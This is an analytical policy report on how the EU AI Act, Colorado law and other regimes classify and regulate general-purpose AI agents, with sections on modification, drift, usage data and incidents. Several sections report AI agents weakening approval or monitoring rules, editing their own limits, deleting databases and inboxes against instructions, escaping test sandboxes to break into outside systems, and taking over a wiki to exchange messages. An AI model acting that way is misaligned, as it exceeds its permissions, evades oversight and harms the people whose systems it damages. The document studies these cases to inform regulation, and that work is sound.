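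If authorities and courts follow paragraph 12, Bisconti and colleagues are right that an agent whose vendor excluded no uses was high-risk from the day of its release. The recruiter therefore could not have made it high-risk by changing its purpose. Their reading also puts the provider's duties on the vendor, which can alter the software. However, they rely on the Commission's view that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. This step is weak because the Commission was discussing people who review a system's output, not customers who put the system to a new use. They also don't work through the case of a vendor that did exclude hiring, where the provider's duties fall either on the recruiter's firm or on nobody.

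The table applies both readings to the office agent. The last column assumes that paragraph 12 survives.

| What happens at the recruiter's firm | Provider if the vendor excluded hiring | Provider if the vendor offered "any office task" |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter asks the agent once to compare two CVs | Probably nobody, because this is misuse | Vendor |
| A recruiter has it rank and reject 200 applicants | Probably the firm, but the firm can dispute this | Vendor |
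| The firm builds a ranking tool on top of the agent | The firm | The firm for its tool, the vendor for the agent |
| The firm gives the agent its own name and logo | Nobody, as long as the agent has no listed use | The firm, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Someone says "clear the inbox", and the agent rejects applicants unprompted | Unclear, possibly nobody | Vendor |

Article 25 is hardest to apply to the last row, because it requires a company to change the system's purpose, and here no company decided anything about hiring. CERRE concludes that the rule is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation where it runs. The firm arguably accepted the risk when it gave an agent access to a mailbox that contained applications. Holding the firm responsible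 on that basis would be sensible, but it would require a very broad reading of "modify the intended purpose".

A vendor could also exploit the requirement that a system "has not been classified as high-risk", since providers classify their own systems. If a vendor wrongly treated its agent as outside the category, it could argue that nobody had classified the agent as high-risk, so the recruiter's firm became the provider. Authorities should reject this argument, because otherwise a vendor could escape its duties by misclassifying its agent. The clause would be safer if it referred to systems that "are not" high-risk.

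### Whether the accidental provider can comply

If the vendor excluded hiring and the recruiter's firm is now the provider, the firm needs a risk management process, a quality management system, technical documentation, an assessment against the Act's requirements and an entry in the EU database. It should have had all of these before the agent read the first application. The duties presumably fall on the firm rather than the recruiter, because the recruiter used the agent on the firm's behalf.

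The firm could do some of this. Providers of hiring systems can carry out the assessment without an outside body. The firm could run the agent on past applications, compare its rankings with recruiters' decisions and look for bias. But it must also document how the system was developed and what data it was trained on, which only the vendor and the model's developer know.

Article 25(2) is supposed to give a customer that becomes the new provider the information it lacks. The original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" and must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

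With this exception, the duty to cooperate rarely matters for general-purpose agents. If the vendor excluded hiring, the recruiter's firm becomes the provider but has no right to the vendor's help. If the vendor excluded nothing, paragraph 12 makes the vendor the provider from the start, so the firm doesn't need the documents. The duty matters mostly for narrower products, such as software built to rank suppliers' catalogues, which a customer adapts to rank job applicants. The maker may never have thought to exclude hiring, and its marketing is not broad enough for paragraph 12 to apply. The duty also still applies when someone rebrands or modifies a system that is already high-risk, because the exception hardly fits such a system.

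Under the exception, a vendor benefits from writing an exclusion but has no reason to check whether customers follow it. The exception also lets vendors sell general-purpose agents for less than dedicated hiring products, whose makers have to pay for compliance.

There is a reasonable case for some exception, because without one any customer could oblige the maker of a cheap email assistant to hand over documentation and testing access by using the assistant for something its maker had forbidden. A fairer version would apply only to vendors that also take reasonable technical steps, such as making the agent refuse to rank applicants. CERRE raises this possibility by asking whether a restriction needs technical safeguards to have effect. It also wants the Commission to settle where in a vendor's materials the restriction must appear.

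Another gap, according to CERRE, is that Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers but contains no matching exception. A firm that builds a recruiting tool on the agent could therefore demand the information under that paragraph. The vendor would probably refuse to sign and end the firm's access for breaching its terms, which would at least stop that use. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and they should address both gaps.

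### Changes to a system that is already high-risk

Suppose the vendor sells the agent for hiring, accepts that it is high-risk and has completed the conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The vendor and its customers must then watch for substantial modifications. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed.

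A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, whether the vendor or a customer changed it. But a company can keep its existing tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE uses to interpret the Act.

CERRE works through the case of a retailer whose vendor assessed a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less certain about smaller changes:

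- using the tool for every vacancy instead of only entry-level ones
- retraining it on the latest 12 months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu
- an upgrade in which the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version

Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. A change made through the settings menu seems the easiest to resolve, because a vendor that offers a setting has presumably foreseen that customers will use it. But the vendor can rely on that argument only if it also assessed the range of values the setting allows. The model upgrade is the most worrying, because it can change every ranking at once while the product looks the same to the recruiter.

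Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers therefore gain freedom by planning broadly, and CERRE notes that this choice also determines how the work of reassessment is divided among the companies involved. A plan consisting only of "the agent will learn from feedback" should not be enough, because nobody could tell when the agent had gone beyond it. A useful plan would specify the kind of data, the measures of performance and the limits beyond which the vendor would withdraw an update.

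CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that approach. The recommendation is still sensible for a bug fix, but it is less convincing for a change of model, even if such changes have become routine.

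Even a properly planned update can cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise the alarm if the patient deteriorates after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its risk scores under a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores outside the range on which its vendor tested it, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. An agent that calls other companies' tools faces the same risk whenever one of those companies releases an update.

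### Memory, new tools and drift

An agent can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Behaviour that the provider anticipated, tested and documented is not a modification, even if it varies from day to day. Learning that alters the model after release may count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. The most difficult kind is emergent drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, accumulates memories that change how it works, or extends its activities beyond the documented uses.

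| Change in an agent sold for hiring | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Chooses a different tool from the documented list | Not a modification |
| Looks up the firm's current job descriptions | Not a modification |
| Retrains on recruiters' corrections | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Remembers which candidates recruiters liked, and adjusts its rankings | Unclear without records of its memory |
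| Starts searching the web for applicants' private lives | Probably substantial, if anyone notices |
| Edits the file that tells it to ask before sending rejections | Candidate for substantial modification |

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour after release even if its model, tools and instructions stay the same. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might record over six months that recruiters tended to interview graduates of one university, and gradually move such applicants up the list. Each day's ranking would look much like the previous day's, with no particular date on which the agent changed.

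Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently be placed on the EU market". They argue that a provider must be able to show that its system still behaves as it did when assessed. If the provider cannot tell when the agent has departed from that behaviour, it cannot meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release. They described this in April 2026 as the current legal position, but because the high-risk duties were postponed, it applies to hiring agents only from December 2027.

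The argument is persuasive if "untraceable" is read strictly. Language models vary from run to run, and a law that banned all unexplained variation would exclude almost every agent. Nannini and colleagues object to a provider that can't distinguish this ordinary variation from a lasting shift. They propose that the provider keep dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that engineers can replay an old task under the old conditions. The provider would also compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a review, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured drift in groups of cooperating agents and found that performance did not decline at a steady rate, which makes occasional checks less reliable.

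The last row of the table comes from Bisconti and colleagues, who argue that an agent that changes the record of its own limits may have substantially modified itself. They tested nine models in a simulated office, using 157 scripted sequences of requests. A sequence typically began with harmless file edits and later included a risky one, such as weakening an approval rule. The agents left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of all scored cases, and in 93.3% of those about loss of control, which often involved monitoring rules or approval steps. They ran each sequence only once per model, so the exact figures could change if the tests were repeated, but 93.3% is too high to be mostly luck.

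In these tests a simulated employee asked for the unsafe edit, so the agents did not decide on their own to escape supervision. If an employee persuades a hiring agent to delete the rule requiring a recruiter's approval, the employer may have made the substantial modification and so become the provider. Bisconti and colleagues recommend keeping such rules where the agent cannot edit them, which would protect both the employer and the applicants.

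### When an altered agent is still the same agent

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the EU AI Act needs a way to determine whether an AI system is still the same system after it changes. The conformity assessment describes a particular system, and monitoring checks whether the system still fits that description. After a substantial modification, the law treats it as a different system.

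Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the same overall level of performance against those requirements. He applies this test to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that it is the same system, with stable accuracy, while many clinicians want a full reassessment. Under Ferrario's test, the requirements for working properly have changed, so the clinicians are right unless the provider planned the changes in advance.

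The test is useful because a system can count as having changed in an important way even if its accuracy is stable. But it combines many requirements into one overall level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of fairness. It also works badly for an agent with a very broad function. A CV-ranking tool has plainly changed function if it starts grading essays, but an agent for "any office task" can take on new tasks without changing function. CERRE identifies an equivalent problem in the law, where a general-purpose system outside the high-risk category has no initial assessment to compare it with. Its vendor can add a memory, a browser and permission to send emails without making the kind of substantial modification that triggers reassessment.

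Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system at the same moment, and finds that the Act has no test of its own for this. For example, two firms may buy identical hiring agents in January and have noticeably different ones by June because each agent has stored different recruiters' preferences. If one firm discovers that its agent marks down applicants with career gaps, the vendor needs to know whether the other firm's agent does too. The vendor's pre-release assessment describes the agent as it was in January and may not describe either firm's agent in June.

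### Colorado's modification rule

Colorado's 2024 Act has a narrower rule. Anyone who makes an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system counts as a developer, but the Act defines this as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Giving an agent permission to delete files would not qualify, however dangerous, unless it also created such a risk. The gradual shift in the agent that came to favour one university would not qualify either, because nobody deliberately changed the agent.

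Like the EU, Colorado made an allowance for planned learning, but it relied on the deployer's plan rather than the provider's. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had to set out the change in its first impact assessment, and the technical documentation had to include it. That suits an agent that learns from one employer's recruiters, since the employer knows more than the vendor about the inputs the agent will receive. After a substantial modification became available, the deployer had 90 days to complete a new impact assessment, which had to state how far its use of the system had departed from the developer's intended uses. An employer using a general office agent to hire people would then have had to record that use, but only after someone had substantially modified the agent.

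Under the 2026 statute, the recruiter's firm has its own duties even if the agent has changed since the firm bought it. A rule that turns customers into providers is therefore much less necessary, and nobody has to decide when the agent became a different system. The firm may still struggle to explain a rejection correctly if it doesn't know that the agent's memory has altered the ranking.

### What monitoring can detect

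The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their use to identify any need for correction. Deployers must also monitor these systems. Under Article 26(5), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. These duties begin only when a system is high-risk, so no one has to check whether an office agent outside the category has become high-risk.

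CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, and says it is unclear whether providers must look for modifications. It considers such monitoring difficult or even impossible for a provider with many customers who connect through their own software. That is too pessimistic about an agent that runs on the provider's servers, where software could flag a batch of 200 application letters. The stronger objection to monitoring is that customers may not want the provider to inspect their mail.

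A firm can check a log of versions and permissions to see whether the vendor has replaced the model or someone has given the agent access to a second mailbox. Small changes in fairness are much harder to detect. Suppose that after an update the agent shortlists 7% of female applicants, down from 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm would need about 1,350 female applicants before the update and the same number after it, far more than it would get from a vacancy that attracts 200 people.

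A vendor can get a better comparison by running the same few thousand test applications through the agent before and after each update, so that differences between groups of applicants don't affect the results. This should show how the new model behaves, but it won't show what the recruiter's agent has learned since January unless the vendor tests a copy that includes the agent's memory.

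## Evidence on actual uses, classification errors and harms outside the lists

The recruiter with the office agent is an invented example, so it can't show how often people use general-purpose tools for hiring. If they rarely do, the gaps in the EU's rules matter little in practice. AI companies can see much of what their customers do and have published some of it, but they mostly sort it by topic or industry, so regulators can learn little from it.

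### What people ask chat assistants to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI researchers wrote the paper with the Harvard economist David Deming. According to OpenAI, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, and Deming wrote on the Forklightning blog that the team used GPT-5 to label the messages. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and writing was the most common work-related use.

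None of these topics matches a listed use. "Writing", for example, includes both a birthday poem and a letter rejecting a job applicant. The study also covers only the consumer product, and a firm that screens applicants may well use a business account or an agent.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a 2025 survey of users, so its figures don't depend on what OpenAI chose to release. Of the respondents, 47.0% had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances and 12.7% for legal guidance. Most such conversations are probably outside the high-risk lists, although their subjects sound close to those on the lists. Asking ChatGPT how to pay off a loan, for example, is different from a bank using AI to decide whether to grant one. The survey also counts people rather than conversations, so someone who asked one health question counts as much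 as someone who asks every day.

Automatic labelling also introduces errors. A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared software's labels with human ones using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Software that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use scored 0.82 on 194 conversations, but software that labelled what the user was trying to do scored only 0.55. Of the conversations it labelled as self-expression, only 35% really were.

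Such errors matter most for rare uses, and hiring is probably a rare use of a chat assistant. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve screening applicants, and the software finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 288 conversations, nearly three times the true number, and fewer than a third of those involve hiring.

### What agents do

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending a message, from customers who connect to its models through their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls and that no other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few percent.

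That suggests most agent activity in early 2026 was outside the high-risk lists, but it doesn't show that listed uses were negligible. Anthropic acknowledges that counting calls gives too much weight to jobs with many steps. For example, a coding agent might make 200 calls to fix a bug, while a recruiting agent might make five to read, rank and reject a batch of applicants. If customers started equal numbers of both jobs, recruiting would be half of the jobs but only 2.4% of the calls. Anthropic also left out groups of similar actions that involved too few calls or customers, so applicant screening could be missing from its comparison of risks even if some customers used agents for it.

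In the study, about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is very similar to what the office agent did when it sent the rejections.

Human control can also change as people get used to a product. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

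If recruiters behave in the same way, a hiring agent could start outside Korea's high-impact category because a person makes each decision, then move gradually towards full automation without any change by its vendor. Recruiters may also be worse than programmers at noticing mistakes, because a programmer can run the code and see it fail, while a wrongly rejected applicant leaves the process before the mistake shows.

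Anthropic's data is also limited to one company's models over a few months. Claude labelled the data, and privacy rules prevent staff from reading the underlying material to check the labels. Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviews an agent's output in the customer's own system. It could detect an agent ranking CVs without knowing whether the ranking influenced anyone's rejection, which is the test under Colorado's law. It also can't tell from the calls what the vendor's sales material promised, and classification under EU law depends on that.

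Researchers could fill some of these gaps by surveying recruiters about which tools they use, what they use them for and whether they still read every application. Recruiters who use an assistant against company policy might not admit it, so the survey would have to be anonymous.

There is some evidence that agents rarely refuse work merely because it belongs to a listed area. In the tests by Bisconti and colleagues, models rejected only five of 1,020 harmless control tasks in high-risk settings. Accepting harmless tasks is the right behaviour, but it means that a vendor whose terms exclude hiring can't assume the model will refuse hiring tasks.

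### Whether people classify systems consistently

In 2023, the German AI organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft EU AI Act but could not clearly classify many of them. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines should settle many of the unclear cases. They can't settle cases that depend on unknown facts, such as how a customer will use an agent designed for any office task.

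Lawyers still disagree about general-purpose systems, as their readings of paragraph 12 show. But they tend to write about hard cases, so published disagreements are weak evidence of how often two lawyers would classify an ordinary system differently. A researcher could measure this by giving several lawyers the same descriptions of ordinary systems and comparing their answers.

The researcher would need to measure more than the percentage of matching answers. Suppose two lawyers each label 20 of 100 systems high-risk but agree on only 10 of those. They still give the same answer for 80 systems, mostly because both put the easy cases outside the category. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.38. For a company with one of the 20 disputed systems, whether it faces the heaviest duties would depend on which lawyer it chose.

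Companies may also ask an AI assistant about the EU Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 open-ended questions about the Act, some of them on classification. Experts wrote up to five criteria for each answer, and another language model judged whether the answer met them. Only two of the five assistants built for this kind of work consistently did better than the three general-purpose ones.

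One hard question concerns a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a licensed AI system to local data and uses it under its own brand. The assistant has to identify the provisions that determine whether the system is high-risk and whether the contractor has become its provider. The grading criteria don't require the assistant to decide either point, so it could get full marks without classifying the system.

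The stricter of the two correctness scores counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. If an assistant meets each of four criteria 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would give a complete answer about 66% of the time. A company that acts on the assistant's answers can easily miss a provision that matters.

The benchmark also uses the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Commission's draft guidelines and the July amendments. Only five of about 50 invited developers took part, so the purpose-built group may not be typical. Virgolin and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark by Davvetas and others that does include risk classification, which is closer to what a vendor needs to know.

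According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and others, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. Such a catalogue can help an authority work out what an agent can do, but not what its vendor intends it for.

### Harms that have come to light

Several reported failures involved kinds of agent that do not obviously fall within the EU's high-risk category. Bisconti and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, despite a freeze on changes. Another coding agent reportedly deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS, which disrupted its service to customers. A third agent began deleting a security researcher's inbox despite instructions to wait for approval.

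Deliberate misuse also falls largely outside the lists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. An influence operation aimed at voters could match the elections entry in Annex III, and some surveillance could match the biometric or policing entries, but fraud and hacking match no entry. Adding them would achieve little, because fraudsters are unlikely to register their systems in an EU database.

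These cases show that serious harm happens outside the lists, but not that most of it does, because harm from listed uses may be harder to notice. A company usually notices quickly when its database disappears, while a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system ranked them. Anthropic's misuse team looks for malicious customers, so it would have no particular reason to look for an employer whose agent unfairly marks down applicants with career gaps. The EU's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems could reveal such cases, but they have not started yet.

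### Models that broke into outside systems during tests

The most serious known cases outside the lists came from AI companies' own security tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta reported a similar incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

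In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the company had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models lacked the security safeguards of released products. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. It considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

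Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million found all four and nothing else as severe. Even a company with complete records of its own tests can overlook a break-in, so incident counts may be too low.

Annex III does not obviously cover any of these cases. None of them involved a decision about a person's job, loan or benefits. Testing a model's hacking ability is not one of the annex's 25 uses, and the infrastructure entry covers AI meant to keep a utility safe, not AI that attacks one. It would be hard to find an entry that covered even an agent openly sold for breaking into computers.

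The duties for models with systemic risk are a much better fit because they cover loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. The Commission also points to two cybersecurity laws. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure design for hardware and software products by the end of 2027, and the NIS2 directive covers the security of networks and information systems. Both seem better suited to making likely victims harder to attack than to controlling how an AI company tests its models.

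Laws that don't sort AI by use can also miss such an incident. Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced models and require reports of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face break-in arguably doesn't qualify. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury, death or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

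### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this probably excludes the break-in from the EU's model rules, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. The duty to report serious incidents doesn't close this gap, since it applies only to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation handles this better, because its independent investigators cover test flights as well as approved aircraft.

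There are three ways to argue that the Act applies after all.

- **The company was already using the model.** In a memorandum on internal deployment, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. If OpenAI's staff already relied on the model for their work, the exemption for earlier testing may have ended. But another exemption covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal research model.
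- **The test took place in the real world.** Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the companies whose systems the models entered were certainly real. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.
- **The company failed to assess the risk.** Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

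The argument about risk assessment looks strongest where the company later released the model it had tested, because an exempt test can still produce evidence about a product on sale. That is true of several of Anthropic's cases. The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI's case because the model chiefly responsible never reached the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission would want to know whether OpenAI had already released it when the test took place.

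A separate OpenAI incident shows that the reporting duty is unclear. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts, until outside researchers noticed. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which duty the report was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. Nothing was stolen from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

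### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), which relies on reporting by Euronews. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel about models escaping control.

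The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although news reports often call this an investigation. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales, and the procedure for imposing one has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

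The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Even with more staff, the EU would need new legislation to regulate this kind of testing under the AI Act if the Commission opens proceedings and the companies successfully invoke the research exemption.

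## Alternatives to sorting AI by use

The models that broke into other companies' systems during security tests had no listed use, so a list of uses could hardly have covered them. Legislators could instead classify AI by what a model can do, who developed it, or what an agent has permission to do. These alternatives cover some cases that lists of uses miss, but most of them would do little to help a rejected job applicant.

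### The case for regulating uses

A general-purpose model causes different problems in different jobs. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable material, and draft legal documents, where it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets. A rule for the model itself has to ignore the differences between these jobs, and the paper says such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares these models to a Swiss army knife, whose dangers depend on which tool someone opens and what they do with it.

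Knowing the use also makes testing more meaningful. If a program ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, an evaluator knows what it should do and what inputs it will receive, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models don't have these advantages, because the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions, its fine-tuning and the organisation around it.

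Sector regulators were already applying rules on employment, credit and housing to software before ChatGPT. An employment regulator knows how to recognize evidence of discrimination and doesn't need to learn how to measure training computation. Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, writes that regulating domestic applications of AI is broadly feasible and already under way, but that compliance with rules on developing the most advanced models is hard to verify (Koonin, 2026).

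The drafting of use-based rules determines whether they leave harmless uses alone, as supporters also say they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the post. They conclude that use-based rules can burden far more companies than rules for a few large developers. Their criticism of the Texas bill is fair, but Colorado's 2026 statute avoids this particular problem by excluding advertising.

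### Four objections and the replies

Nobody can say before its release what an agent built for any office task will be used for. This is a good objection to the EU's practice of classifying systems before sale. It doesn't apply to Colorado's practice of waiting for a decision about a person, because by then the agent has a specific use. A firm that recruits with the agent is using it for hiring, whatever the vendor built it for. The drawback of waiting is that the main duties fall on the employer, which cannot retrain the model.

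EU classification also depends on descriptions that providers control, and Gasiola and colleagues expect providers to resist a high-risk label. Authorities can respond by reading all of a provider's materials together, as the Commission's draft guidelines propose. Legislators can also set the employer's duties regardless of how the provider describes the system, as Colorado's did. Companies can manipulate other legal triggers too. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, although the resulting crops may be just as risky. A threshold for training computation similarly gives developers an incentive to change their methods while keeping the same result.

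Users will find uses for AI that no legislator listed. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers, who are mostly generalists, can foresee these uses, and they worry that rules based on use will write today's assumptions about work into law. Lists of high-risk uses mostly name decisions, though, and these change slowly, which reduces the problem. Employers chose among applicants before AI agents existed, so an entry for hiring still works when an agent does it in a new way. Lists work less well for activities that had no earlier equivalent, such as long conversations with an artificial companion.

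The hardest objection to answer is that some harms don't fall within any sector. Suppose the recruiter's firm asks its office agent to collect a supplier's latest prices. The price page requires a login, so the agent finds an old password in the mailbox, signs in and overwrites part of the supplier's order database, costing the supplier $40,000. Nobody has made a decision about a person, and the supplier never agreed to deal with an agent.

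Ball and Ramakrishnan have more serious cases in mind, such as an AI system that blackmails its user. Regulating the user makes little sense in such cases, because the model acquired the dangerous trait in training and the user has little chance of detecting it. Wang and colleagues favour rules about uses, but they accept regulation of the technology itself under three conditions: rules about uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with making biological weapons could meet these conditions.

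The supplier's loss is probably too small to justify such an exception. The supplier could sue, or report the unauthorised access to the police, but only after the damage is done and only if it can find out whose agent signed in.

### Rules based on capability

Under a capability-based rule, a model's developer would take on duties once tests showed the model could do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. Existing laws mostly use training computation as a stand-in for capability. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, computation correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and a threshold based on it automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could identify which companies were scaling up by tracking their purchases of chips and energy.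 These advantages shrink as developers improve models by means other than scaling up, as Anthropic has done.

Testing directly for the dangerous ability seems better, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding it triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. A law could solve this by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another trigger, probably computation or company size, to determine which developers must run them.

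Capability can also depend on several models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Testing each separately could miss what they can do together. Dozens of small models working in parallel may also be more dangerous than one large model that exceeds the threshold.

A capability test would mostly measure the wrong thing for the office agent. Almost any current language model can rank 200 application letters, so a test for that ability would cover nearly every model. The agent also needed no hacking skill to damage the supplier's database, because it had a working password.

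### Rules based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier of AI development. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks. A drug maker's later conduct usually does not make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's failures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. An AI company's ongoing conduct can also create risks, for example if it guards its technical secrets badly, fails to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

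This approach also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, which is difficult for agents that change after release. A company could regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds, regardless of how it divides its technology into models.

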